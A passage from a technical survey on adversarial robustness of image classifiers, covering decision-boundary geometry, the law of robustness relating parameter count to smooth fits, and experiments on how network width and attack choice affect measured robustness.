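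The nearest-neighbour boundary wound between the blobs and left wide margins. The boundaries of all three networks were much simpler and passed closer to the blobs. Even the widest network, with 1,000 units per layer, learned a boundary that was too simple to be robust, though this comparison is based on pictures rather than measured margins.

We have reason to expect large margins from the nearest-neighbour rule, because it guarantees every training example a margin of half the distance to the closest example of another class. If two training examples with different labels are a distance D apart, any classifier that fits both must switch labels somewhere between them, so at least one has a margin of D/2 or less. The guarantee becomes a weakness when a training example is mislabelled, because the rule then gives the wrong label to a large area around it.

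Training on finer labels also made decision boundaries more complex and networks more robust. Sanyal and colleagues gave each disc its own class during training and merged the classes afterwards. The resulting boundary was more complex than that of an ordinary two-class network, and its margins were larger. An adversarially trained network had the most complex boundary and the largest margins. Sanyal and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on the 100 fine classes of CIFAR-100 and combined its outputs into broader groups. It had a lower adversarial error at every perturbation size tested than a ResNet-50 trained directly on the broader groups. The two networks were almost the same size, so capacity is unlikely to explain the difference.

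A classifier may also be too inflexible to use the most robust feature of the data. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) attribute adversarial vulnerability to classifiers that are not flexible enough for their task. In their main example, images in one class contain a vertical line and images in the other contain a horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. A linear classifier cannot detect the line's orientation, but it can classify every image correctly by adding up the pixels. In a 2 × 2 image with a = 0.05, an l2 perturbation of length 0.1 cancels this shift in brightness. No linear classifier that gets every image right has a larger average margin.

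A quadratic classifier can detect the orientation. If the top two pixels are p and q and the bottom two are r and s, the score (p − s)(r − q) is 1 for either vertical line and −1 for either horizontal line, whatever the value of a. The smallest perturbation that brings the score to zero makes one of the two differences equal to zero, and its length is 1/√2, or about 0.71. This margin is seven times that of the linear classifier, although the boundary is now two flat surfaces that cross and divide the space into four parts instead of two.

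Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard prove upper limits on the average margin of accurate linear and quadratic classifiers. The linear limit depends on the distance between the average inputs of the two classes, and the quadratic limit depends on the difference between their second moments, which describe how pixels vary together. On many datasets, the quadratic measure of separation is much larger than the linear one. The limits therefore allow a more flexible classifier to have larger margins, but training may not produce them.

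### What low curvature guarantees

Low curvature does have a provable consequence for random noise. Suppose an input with d dimensions lies at a distance r from a nearly flat boundary. A random step of length 1 typically moves it only about 1/√d towards the boundary, so random noise must be about r√d long to cross. For an ImageNet classifier, √d is roughly 400. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extend this to an attacker who can choose the worst perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions, which must be about r√(d/m) long. If m is 1% of d, this is only 10r, so a mostly random perturbation can still be small when it crosses the boundary.

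This holds only if the boundary is very flat, because the random step is so long. A boundary with curvature κ departs from a flat surface by about κ(r√d)²/2, or κr²d/2, over the roughly r√d that the noise moves sideways. This departure is small compared with r only if κrd is small. The condition in their theorem has the same form, requiring κr to be below roughly 0.2m/d.

They tested the prediction on four image classifiers: two versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet. For each network they averaged the results over 1,000 images and tried subspaces with as few as d/100 dimensions. The measured perturbations were 1.00 to 1.10 times as long as the formula predicts. This close fit suggests that the boundaries are nearly flat around typical images. Two-dimensional cross-sections also showed little bending, except where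 boundaries between different pairs of classes meet.

These classifiers are still easy to fool with adversarial perturbations. Low curvature determines how much larger a random perturbation must be than an adversarial one to fool the classifier, but it doesn't set a minimum distance between the boundary and the data.

### Boundaries after adversarial training

The best evidence that flatter boundaries lie further from the data comes from adversarial training. Paiton and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained versions of two networks on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and continued until they had 50 perpendicular directions.

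An l2 perturbation of length 0.25, in the direction where the decision boundary was closest, cut the standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 95.3% to 1.9%. The adversarially trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 79.9%. Its boundary was also flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images.

This correlation does not show that flatness produces large margins. Adversarial training directly pushes the boundary away from the data, so the flattening could be a side effect. Geometry alone accounts for part of the link. If a boundary curls around an input and comes no closer than a distance r, its curvature at the nearest point cannot exceed 1/r, because a tighter curl would bring other parts of the boundary closer than r. A larger margin therefore limits this kind of curvature, but it does not limit how sharply a boundary can jut towards the input.

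In Paiton and colleagues' measurements, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. Even in the tenth direction, a perturbation of length 0.25 changed the standard ResNet-50's label on about nine in ten of the images. The boundary is therefore close across a large, continuous range of directions, which is easier to reconcile with a broad surface near the data than with a jagged one. This also counts against the idea that standard networks are vulnerable because their boundaries have sharp spikes, since spikes would bring the boundary close in only a few isolated directions and leave it far away in between.

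Architecture mattered much less than the training method. The two networks with standard training had similar boundary distances and broadly similar curvature. Of the two adversarially trained networks, the WideResNet had larger margins, but their training settings also differed. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because it covers only two architectures and the WideResNet's curvature was measured on only 10 images.

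The flattening can be consistent with Sanyal and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes boundaries more complex. The staircase, for example, follows a more complicated route than a straight line but is flat everywhere except at its corners. Paiton and colleagues measured local bending around photographs, while Sanyal and colleagues judged the overall shape of boundaries in two-dimensional toy problems.

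### Thick and thin boundaries

Thickness is related to the margin but can change independently of it. For a two-class linear classifier with weights w, the thickness at Yang and colleagues' settings is ln 7/‖w‖₂, or about 1.95/‖w‖₂. In the earlier example with points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), suppose both classifiers are scaled to give those points scores of 3 and −3. The upright boundary then has weights (3, 0) and a thickness of 0.65, while the tilted one has weights (3, 300) and a thickness of 0.0065. The tilted boundary's thickness and margin are both a hundred times smaller. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that if a linear classifier must give every training point a score of at least a fixed size, a thicker boundary limits how far it can tilt.

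But doubling the upright classifier's weights to (6, 0) halves its thickness to 0.32 and leaves every margin the same.

Yang and colleagues found that networks with thicker decision boundaries were usually more robust. They trained several CIFAR-10 architectures without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), with the standard amount, and with mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. Thickness increased in that order, and so did accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions. They then adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks with five kinds of regularisation. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy, and that accuracy differed less between training and test images. The average margin did not distinguish the more robust networks from the less robust ones.

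That last finding does not mean that thickness matters more than the margin. An input counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly and its margin exceeds the budget, so the individual margins are enough to determine it. An average margin can hide this information, because a few inputs far from the boundary can offset many that are close. Yang and colleagues also had to approximate each margin along the direction of an attack.

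They tried to thicken the boundary by blending some training images with pure noise, which they treated as an eleventh class. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8/255 to 11.7%, from 2.0% with ordinary mixup, while clean accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.4%. The network is still fragile, but it became more robust with almost no change in size.

### Whether larger networks have rougher boundaries

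Extra width makes more complicated boundaries possible. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that, under certain conditions, each class must occupy a single connected region unless some layer has more units than the input has dimensions. In a test with two-dimensional inputs, a network with two hidden units learned an essentially straight boundary. A network with three could divide a class into separate regions, and adding more units made this easier.

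Somepalli and colleagues varied the width of a ResNet-18 through a parameter k, which sets the number of filters in each layer. The standard network has k = 64, and the narrowest they plotted had k = 1. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, once with correct labels and once with 20% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones.

With the wrong labels included, the network with k = 4 was too small to fit the training data. In the plotted plane, it labelled only one of the three training images correctly, and with low confidence. At k = 10 the network could fit most of the training data, its test error peaked, and its decision regions broke into many small pieces. By k = 20 the fragmentation had decreased and the boundaries were smooth again. With correct labels, the network fitted all three images confidently by k = 4, and the boundaries changed little as it became wider.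 *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* reports a similar rise and fall in fragmentation for networks trained on partly corrupted labels.

The effect of shrinking a network depends on its starting size and on how many training labels are wrong. With 20% wrong labels, going from k = 20 to k = 10 makes the boundary rougher. Going from k = 10 to k = 4 makes it smoother, but the network then fits the training data poorly. With clean labels, these changes in size have little effect on the boundary. Architecture also matters. In Somepalli and colleagues' plots, fully connected networks had much more fragmented regions than convolutional ones.

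These slices provide little evidence about margins, because a plane through three photographs is unlikely to contain the direction in which the boundary is closest. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions and a plane has two, so if such planes behaved like random ones, the boundary would be about 39 times as far away within the plane as in the full space, by the √(d/m) rule.

Regions that look separate in a slice may also connect outside it, as the two arms of a horseshoe do. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) describes attempts to build curved surfaces that stay within one class. All 1,000 attempts succeeded for each of two trained CIFAR-100 networks. Each attempt started from a simple patch that typically had the right label at only 81% to 84% of the points tested, so the surface had to bend around areas of other classes. The method checks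 only sampled points, so it could miss areas of other classes between them.

Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, measured smoothness around the training images without counting regions. Their basic measure is

J = average over training images of ‖gradient of the loss with respect to the input‖₂

A low value means that a tiny change to a training image hardly affects the loss. To cover a larger area around each image, they also averaged the slope along paths of increasingly altered versions of it, for example with changes in brightness and contrast.

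As the networks grew, this sharpness rose to a peak and then fell, following the double descent of the test error. Among networks that fitted the training data exactly, larger ones had smoother fits. The peak was highest around mislabelled images. This is direct evidence against the claim that more parameters always make a function rougher, and it does not depend on two-dimensional slices.

A flat loss is weak evidence of a large margin. For example, with the standard logistic loss, a linear classifier with weights (3, 0) has a loss gradient of length 0.14 at the point (1, 0). Doubling the weights leaves the margin at 1 but reduces the gradient to 0.015, so the classifier becomes about ten times smoother by Gamba and colleagues' measure. The same change makes the boundary half as thick by Yang and colleagues' measure.

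Smoothness around a mislabelled image can be harmful. Gamba and colleagues found that large networks predict the training label over a wide area around each image, even when the label is wrong. Such a prediction is stable under small perturbations, but the network misclassifies any correctly labelled test image in that area. They also found that a smoother function did not always perform better on new data. They still regard the overall trend as support for the law of robustness, the theorem that a smooth fit requires many parameters.

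## Theory: how many parameters a smooth fit needs

Solving n equations usually takes n unknowns, so a network with about n parameters can usually fit n training examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a smooth fit can take far more. Suppose the inputs have d dimensions, the labels lie between −1 and 1, and the network has p parameters. Under three assumptions, there is a high probability that every network that fits the training data to below the noise level of the labels has an l2 Lipschitz constant L of at least about

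√(nd/p)

This bound, known as the law of robustness, omits logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the noise and on how far the fit's error is below the noise level. If p is about n, L must be at least about √d. The bound falls to a constant only when p is about nd. With d = 100, the smoothest possible fit therefore needs about a hundred times as many parameters as a fit that doesn't have to be smooth.

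The inputs here have length about 1. Two random points on a unit sphere in many dimensions are about 1.4 apart, so a function that equals 1 at one point and −1 at the other needs a slope of at least about 1.4. Any fit to random labels therefore has an L bounded below by a constant.

The bound is close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke fit the data by placing a smooth bump at each training input. The bump's height equals the label, and it falls to zero before it reaches any other training input. Each bump takes d numbers for its position and one for its height, so n(d + 1) parameters are enough for a constant L. With fewer parameters, they first project the inputs onto p/n dimensions. This brings the inputs closer together, so the bumps must be steeper, and L rises to about √(nd/p).

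### The three assumptions

Isoperimetry is a condition on the inputs. For any function f with Lipschitz constant L and any t > 0, it requires that

probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

where c is a constant. In high dimensions, a function with a gentle slope therefore takes nearly the same value on almost every input. For example, the first coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere could be anything from −1 to 1, but in 10,000 dimensions it is typically about 0.01. Gaussian data and uniform data on spheres and cubes satisfy the condition. The law also covers mixtures of a limited number of such distributions, which could represent different classes. Real images fill only a small part of pixel space, so Bubeck and Sellke hope that a smaller "effective dimension" can take the place of the pixel count. They show that it can for some curved surfaces.

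The parameters must be bounded by some polynomial in n and d, and a small change in them must cause only a small change in the function. Otherwise one parameter could replace many, as θ does in the classifier based on sin(θx). Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that violates the law with a single adjustable parameter, whose enormous range lets it select from a vast list of functions. But *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law, up to one logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear units and no limit on the weights.

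The law also requires noisy labels, meaning the input does not fully determine the label. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label given the input, and the law applies only to networks whose mean squared training error is below σ² by a fixed amount. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. If the labels are 1 and −1 and 3.3% of them are flipped at random, σ² is about 0.13, and a network with a clearly lower training error must have fitted some of the flips. Without noise, the labels might follow a smooth rule that a small network can represent exactly, so no such lower bound could hold.

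### Why the law holds

Bubeck and Sellke start by fixing a single function before drawing the data, and ask how likely it is to fit random labels. In the simplest case, each label is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the fit must be exact.

1. Take a function f with Lipschitz constant L. The values 1 and −1 are 2 apart, so at least one of them is 1 or more away from f's average. By isoperimetry, f takes that value at a random input with a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
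2. About half of the n examples have that label, and they are independent. The probability that f fits them all is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.
3. A family of N such functions has N chances to fit the data. The probability that at least one succeeds is at most N·exp(−nd/L²), which is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L².
4. A network has infinitely many parameter settings, but because the parameters are bounded, rounding each one to the nearest of k values hardly changes the function. That leaves k^p functions, so log N = p·log k. Setting this equal to nd/L² and solving for L gives √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor.

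For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples in 100 dimensions and e^1000 functions to choose from, which corresponds to roughly 1,000 parameters. If L = 5, each function fits with a probability of about e^−4000, so almost certainly none of them fits. If L = 20, the probability is about e^−250, and the argument no longer rules out a fit. The crossover is at L = 10, which is √(nd/p).

The full proof also covers approximate fits. A function whose training error is below the noise level must correlate with the noise in the labels, and the same counting argument limits how many smooth functions can do so.

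For a network with many layers, the bound becomes √(nd/p) divided by the square root of the depth, but the dependence on depth almost disappears if the product of the layers' weight norms stays moderate. The formula alone would favour deep networks over wide ones with the same number of parameters, but Bubeck and Sellke know of no example in which depth helps in this way.

### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

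MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd would be 47 million if d were the pixel count. Bubeck and Sellke instead assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives 0.9 million to 9 million parameters. They compare this range with the networks of Mądry and colleagues, whose robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about 3 million. They call the law's prediction "far more accurate" than the classical rule of one parameter per equation, which would give 60,000. But the jump at 200,000 is slightly closer, as a ratio, to 60,000 than to 0.9 million, and only the later improvement falls within the predicted range.

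Bubeck and Sellke describe the comparison as "highly speculative". The law concerns training error and l2 slopes, while Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy on test images under l-infinity attacks. The noise level of MNIST is also a guess.

The ImageNet estimate is even less certain. The dataset has about 14 million images with roughly 200,000 values each. Bubeck and Sellke suppose that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000 and arrive at 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. Networks then being trained for robustness on ImageNet had 100 million to 1 billion parameters, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest that good robust models might not exist yet simply because the networks were too small.

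This conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which gives 14 million times 40, or 560 million parameters, within the range already in use. They warn that such estimates may be too low for this purpose, because data on a small surface can behave as if they had more dimensions.

### What does not follow

The law gives a lower bound on L, so a smooth fit to noisy data requires a large network. Size doesn't guarantee smoothness, though, and even a network with a trillion parameters can be extremely steep. A small network can be smooth if it does not fit the noise. For example, a network that gives the same output for every input has L = 0.

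Early stopping also avoids the bound, because the law doesn't apply if training ends when the error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke suggest this, and cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter on adversarial training as support. Someone who prefers small networks can therefore accept the law and argue that small networks are useful because they cannot fit the noise. That is reasonable, but it gives no reason to expect a small network to be more robust than a large one whose training was stopped early.

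The law still applies when a large network is compressed. If only s of the p parameters are nonzero, s replaces p in the bound, and the size of the original network affects the bound only logarithmically. Bubeck and Sellke reach the same conclusion about distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one.

L is also a worst-case slope, so a large L does not imply small margins, and the law does not directly limit robust accuracy. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the training data even if its average squared slope is exponentially small.

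Isoperimetry limits how robust a classifier of any size can be on new inputs. Let s(x) be the distance from x to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The slope of s is at most 1, so by isoperimetry s usually stays within about 1/√d of its average. If both labels are common, s is often positive and often negative, so its average is close to zero. Most inputs therefore lie within about 1/√d of the boundary.

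In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) use results of this kind to argue that only perturbations of about 1/√d or less are meaningful on such data. A network with a slope of about √d can withstand perturbations of that size, so the law requires only about n parameters instead of nd. The requirement of nd parameters matters more for mixtures in which each class can have its own cluster far from the others.

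### Weaker assumptions and other measures

Wu and colleagues dropped isoperimetry and proved a lower bound of about √(n/p) for any data in a bounded region, in any norm. This bound lacks the factor d, so about n parameters might be enough for a smooth fit. The result is compatible with the original law because a bound for all data must hold even for the easiest data, such as inputs that vary only along a straight line, which have an effective dimension of 1 however many pixels they contain. They see their result as consistent with experience on CIFAR-10, where a model with a million parameters can robustly fit 50,000 images.

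They also proved that L must be at least of order n^(1/d), however many parameters the network has. As n grows, the training inputs get closer together, and noise gives some close neighbours different labels. This effect is negligible at ordinary sizes. With n = 60,000 and d = 10, n^(1/d) is about 3, and the constants in the theorem reduce the bound on L to less than 0.004. The effect matters only when n grows faster than exponentially with d.

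Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, extended the law to inputs with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows. The original rate still holds if p, times a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61n. For much larger networks, the bound weakens to about n√d/p, which reaches a constant at p = n√d. With d = 10,000, that is 100 parameters per training example instead of 10,000. The number of parameters a smooth fit needs therefore depends heavily on how the data are distributed, which nobody knows precisely for real images.

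Shmalo's work shows that the capacity that matters in a two-layer ReLU network is its number of distinct folds, the places where a unit switches on or off and the otherwise linear function bends. If the network has k distinct folds, with k no larger than n, and fits the data below the noise level, L must be at least about √(n/k), up to a logarithmic factor. Redundant units that add no folds do not lower this bound. A function therefore needs many folds to fit noisy labels without being steep, contrary to the intuition that more bends make a function more fragile.

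Because rescaling a classifier's scores changes L but not the boundary, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, work with the average margin instead. They consider classifiers whose training error is clearly below the lowest error that any classifier in the family achieves on new data. When p is at least n, they prove that

average margin ≤ about √(p/(nd))

again ignoring constants. With about n parameters, the average margin can be at most about 1/√d, and a constant average margin requires about nd. This version covers finite families of classifiers, with log N in the role of p. For networks with continuous parameters, they prove a similar bound on the average of |score|/L, which is the margin that the Lipschitz constant guarantees and may be much smaller than the true one.

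Von Berg and colleagues also trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each fitted at least 99% of the training labels. They estimated each network's average margin by increasing the size of an attack until the label changed, and found that wider networks had larger average margins. But the fully connected networks, which had 128 to 2,048 units per layer, classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the average margin includes misclassified images. A larger average margin therefore doesn't necessarily mean higher robust accuracy.

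A smooth fit to noisy training data can be much less robust on new data than on the data it was trained on. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the clean training error is T, an attack with budget ε raises it to at most (√T + Lε)². The expected error on attacked test inputs is at least σ². If σ² = 0.25, T = 0.04, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the error under attack is at most 0.09 on the training data but is expected to be at least 0.25 on test data. The paper's lower bounds on L do not depend directly on p, so they leave open whether larger networks close this gap.

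### What training finds

The law limits which functions a network can represent, but it does not show whether training will find a smooth one. Theorems about particular models and training methods are less favourable to large networks.

Hassani and Javanmard studied random features regression, which uses a two-layer network whose N hidden units have fixed random weights. Training adjusts only the N output weights. They assumed adversarial training and labels that are a linear function of the input plus noise. They derived an exact formula for the error under attack when the number of training examples, the input dimension and N are all large and in fixed proportion. With almost no perturbation, the error follows the double-descent curve and is lowest with infinitely many hidden units.

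With an attacker, adding units often raised the error. With three training examples per dimension, no label noise and an l2 budget of up to 0.5, the error was lowest at an N somewhat larger than n and rose beyond that. With a budget of 0.1 and 100 or more examples per dimension, the error rose with N over the whole range at one of the plotted noise levels. With a budget of 1, enough to shift the true signal by one standard deviation, the trained model did worse at every size than a model that always predicts zero.

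These results are compatible with the law because adversarial training can give up some accuracy on the training points to gain robustness around them. The best model may therefore not fit below the noise level, and the law applies only to models that do. Random features also use parameters inefficiently, since training cannot move the folds. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) showed, as Peter reports, that random features stay non-robust in its setting however many there are, while certain networks in the "neural tangent kernel" regime, where training changes each weight only slightly, become as smooth as the law allows once p reaches about nd.

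Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, examined width, depth and the initial weights together. They measured average sensitivity, which is roughly how much a small random perturbation changes the output, relative to the perturbation's maximum size. For a ReLU network with k layers of m units and o outputs, they derived an upper bound of about

√(k³m/d)·exp(−m/k³) + √(o/d)

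This formula assumes that training barely changes the weights and that they start from He initialisation, a standard choice that keeps signals at roughly the same strength from layer to layer. As the width grows, the first term rises until m = k³/2 and then falls towards zero. In a four-layer network, it peaks at about 27/√d when each layer has 32 units, and it is below 0.01/√d by 640 units per layer. In experiments on MNIST with widths from 16 to 16,384, measured sensitivity also rose and then fell.

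This could explain some of the disagreement about size, since widening may make a very narrow network less robust but a larger one more robust. Earlier upper bounds on sensitivity, including one by Boxi Wu and colleagues, grow with the square root of the width, but this does not prove that sensitivity itself grows. Average sensitivity to random perturbations is also weak evidence about attacks, which use the worst direction.

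Sensitivity increased with depth under He initialisation but decreased with depth under LeCun initialisation, whose weights are smaller by a factor of √2. Much of this difference comes from the scale of the outputs. In a ReLU network without biases, dividing a layer's weights by √2 divides every output by √2 and leaves every label unchanged. Before training, the same random draw therefore gives the same boundary and margins under either initialisation.

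Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give the clearest proof that size is not sufficient for robustness. They consider two-layer ReLU networks and n nearly orthogonal training inputs of length √d. For any labels, there is a robust network in which each training example has its own unit, active at no other example, so an attacker needs a perturbation of roughly √d/4 to change a label. This network has n units with d weights each, or about nd parameters, the same number that appears in the law.

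Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, does not find this network. With the standard logistic loss, once it classifies every training example correctly, it moves towards solutions that satisfy the conditions for giving every example a score of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. If both labels are reasonably common and n is small enough compared with d, every such solution is vulnerable to a single perturbation of length about √(d/n). Adding it to the examples of one class and subtracting it from those of the other changes the predicted label of every training example.

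A linear classifier shows where this length comes from. If the inputs are exactly orthogonal, the smallest weight vector that gives each input x_i a score equal to its label y_i is

w = (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ)/d

The weight vector w has length √(n/d), so the margin is 1/‖w‖₂ = √(d/n). The weights stay small because all the examples contribute to one shared direction, and an attacker can use that direction to attack any of them. With n = d = 10,000, the margin is 1, compared with about 25 for the network that gives each example its own unit.

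The theorem holds for any width, so it does not favour smaller networks either. It covers only two-layer networks and training sets that are small relative to the input dimension. But in Vardi and colleagues' experiments with much larger training sets, the same kind of perturbation still changed almost every label, and changing the network's width did not affect how large the perturbation had to be.

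## Image classifiers trained on ordinary data

Theory does not predict which function training will find, so only experiments can show whether larger networks are more robust in practice. Many studies of architecture use adversarial training, and *NERO-Net* (2026) points out that this makes the architecture's contribution hard to isolate. Networks trained only on unaltered images avoid that problem, but they are so easy to fool that the choice of attack or robustness measure can determine which size appears most robust.

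### Widening Inception v3

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, varied the width of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and kept the rest of its design the same. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by a factor ρ between 0.5 and 2. The parameter count grows roughly with ρ², so the largest network had about 16 times as many parameters as the smallest. At each width they trained one network on unaltered images and another with adversarial training. They measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on unaltered images.

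Networks of intermediate width were the most robust without adversarial training. Among adversarially trained networks, robustness increased steadily with width, and one-step attacks did almost no damage at twice the normal width.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the ordinary networks gained robustness until they were large enough to "overfit in some respect". Clean accuracy kept rising with width, so this can't have been overfitting in the usual sense. They trained only one network of each kind at each width, so some of the decline in robustness could be chance variation between training runs.

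The gains with adversarial training were clearest against weak attacks. The networks had trained on one-step perturbations, which gave little protection against iterative attacks. At a budget of 16/255, one iterative attack cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained Inception v3 of normal width from 77.4% to 1.5%. Wider networks still tended to resist iterative attacks better, with some exceptions, but none of the networks had a ratio close to 1.

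Adding depth gave a different result from adding width. When Kurakin and colleagues added two blocks to Inception v3, the network became slightly more robust to a one-step attack with a budget of 2/255. Accuracy under attack rose from 30.8% to 33.5% with standard training, and from 73.5% to 75.4% with adversarial training. This attack was also a weak one.

### Eighteen ImageNet models

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 published ImageNet classifiers from seven families, ranging from 0.5 million to 144 million parameters. For each network, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would make it choose a randomly selected wrong class. They used an iterated version of FGSM for l-infinity perturbations and the Carlini–Wagner attack for l2 perturbations.

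The more accurate networks tended to be easier to fool. Su and colleagues fitted a line to the six networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness:

l-infinity perturbation needed = 0.029 · ln(1 − clean accuracy) + 0.062

AlexNet, the oldest of the 18 models, has a clean accuracy of 56.9%, for which the formula gives a perturbation of about 0.038. For NASNet, the most accurate at 82.7%, it gives 0.011. By this formula, halving the error rate lowers robustness by about 0.02.

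Size doesn't explain the pattern. ResNet-v2-152 has about as many parameters as AlexNet (60.6 million versus 60 million), but the formula gives it a perturbation of only 0.018. One of the MobileNets, with about 1.4 million parameters, was among the most vulnerable networks on every measure, even though its accuracy was barely higher than AlexNet's. Su and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than size.

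Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, the deeper networks required slightly larger l-infinity perturbations to fool them. They were also more accurate, so accuracy and robustness increased together within these families. The trade-off between the two appears across different designs, but these differ in much more than network size, and the 18 networks also take images of different sizes.

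### Whether to divide by clean accuracy

The intermediate optimum that Kurakin and colleagues found may depend on their decision to divide robust accuracy by clean accuracy. Suppose a small network labels 60 of 100 images correctly, and still labels 30 of them correctly under attack. A larger network labels 80 correctly, and 36 of those under attack. The larger network has higher robust accuracy (36% vs. 30%) but a lower ratio (45% vs. 50%). The extra images it gets right are probably hard ones with small margins, so an attacker can easily change their predicted labels.

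Clean accuracy kept rising with width in the Inception experiment, so robust accuracy may have peaked at a larger width than the ratio did, or not peaked at all.

Robust accuracy has the opposite weakness, because a network can score higher just by classifying more unaltered images correctly, even if it is no harder to fool on the rest. Attacking only the images that each network classifies correctly doesn't solve this, because it just divides robust accuracy by clean accuracy. Su and colleagues used a better check, which was to compare every network on the same images. They used the 327 images that all 18 classifiers labelled correctly, and the trade-off between accuracy and robustness remained.

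### Attacks that fail

A weak attack can make every network look robust. Su and colleagues used one-step FGSM to push images into a chosen wrong class, and the attack succeeded less than 3% of the time at every setting. The iterated version, run for ten steps, succeeded on most images for all 18 networks.

An attack can even raise a classifier's accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples and found that it correctly labelled 76.6% of unaltered images but 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered by up to 8/255. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains a clue to the label, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers call this effect "label leaking", and it disappeared when they used attacks that did not need the correct label.

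Comparisons can also mislead when an attack depends on the scale of the logits. The Carlini–Wagner attack has an optional setting, κ, that requires the wrong class's logit to exceed the others by a fixed amount. With κ = 40, the attack almost never succeeded against MobileNet-0.50-160, although Su and colleagues' other tests show that this network is one of the easiest to fool. Some networks have a narrower range of logits than others, so a fixed gap is harder to reach.

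Gradient masking is harder to spot. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes three forms of it: gradients that are missing or incorrect, gradients that vary because the classifier behaves randomly, and gradients that vanish or explode. Gradients can vanish even in an ordinary network with no defence. If the network gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, the loss is nearly flat around the image. FGSM and the usual l-infinity version of PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so in principle they work even when the gradient is small, but rounding errors can make it inaccurate or zero.

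There are two simple tests for gradient masking. The first, from *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), is to check that attacks that use gradients do better than attacks that don't, as they should. The second is to switch to a stronger attack, which, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains, should not greatly reduce the accuracy of a truly robust network. The networks tested in the 2022 paper include one with ordinary training and artificially clipped gradients, which stood out because its accuracy under FGSM poorly predicted its accuracy under AutoAttack.

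### Transfer between networks of different sizes

Transfer attacks don't use the target's gradients, but their success depends on how similar the target is to the source, which can distort comparisons between networks of different sizes. Kurakin and colleagues trained two copies of Inception v3 and one of the larger Inception v4, then tested perturbations that had fooled one network on the others. With a basic iterative attack at 16/255, perturbations from each copy of Inception v3 fooled the other 41% or 46% of the time, depending on which was the target. Perturbations from Inception v4 fooled the same two targets 35% and 39% of the time, respectively. The v3 networks therefore looked six or seven percentage points more robust when the source was a larger network of a different design.

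Su and colleagues tested how well adversarial perturbations transfer across all 306 ordered pairs of their 18 networks. The success rate of an iterated attack was close to 100% between ResNets of different depths, among DenseNets, and among VGG networks. Transfer to other families could be far less successful. It could also work better in one direction than in the other. Perturbations computed on VGG-16 often fooled Inception-v2, but those computed on Inception-v2 did not work well against VGG.

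### When Carlini–Wagner disagreed with PGD

In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin report that wider networks resisted FGSM and PGD better than narrower ones but were more vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack. They widened a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained it on unaltered images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and attacked only the images it classified correctly.

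Sun and colleagues also found that the gradient of the loss at each input shrank as the networks became wider. They argue that extra capacity gives no "real robustness", because the small gradients hindered FGSM and PGD but not the Carlini–Wagner attack, which does not use the gradient of the original loss.

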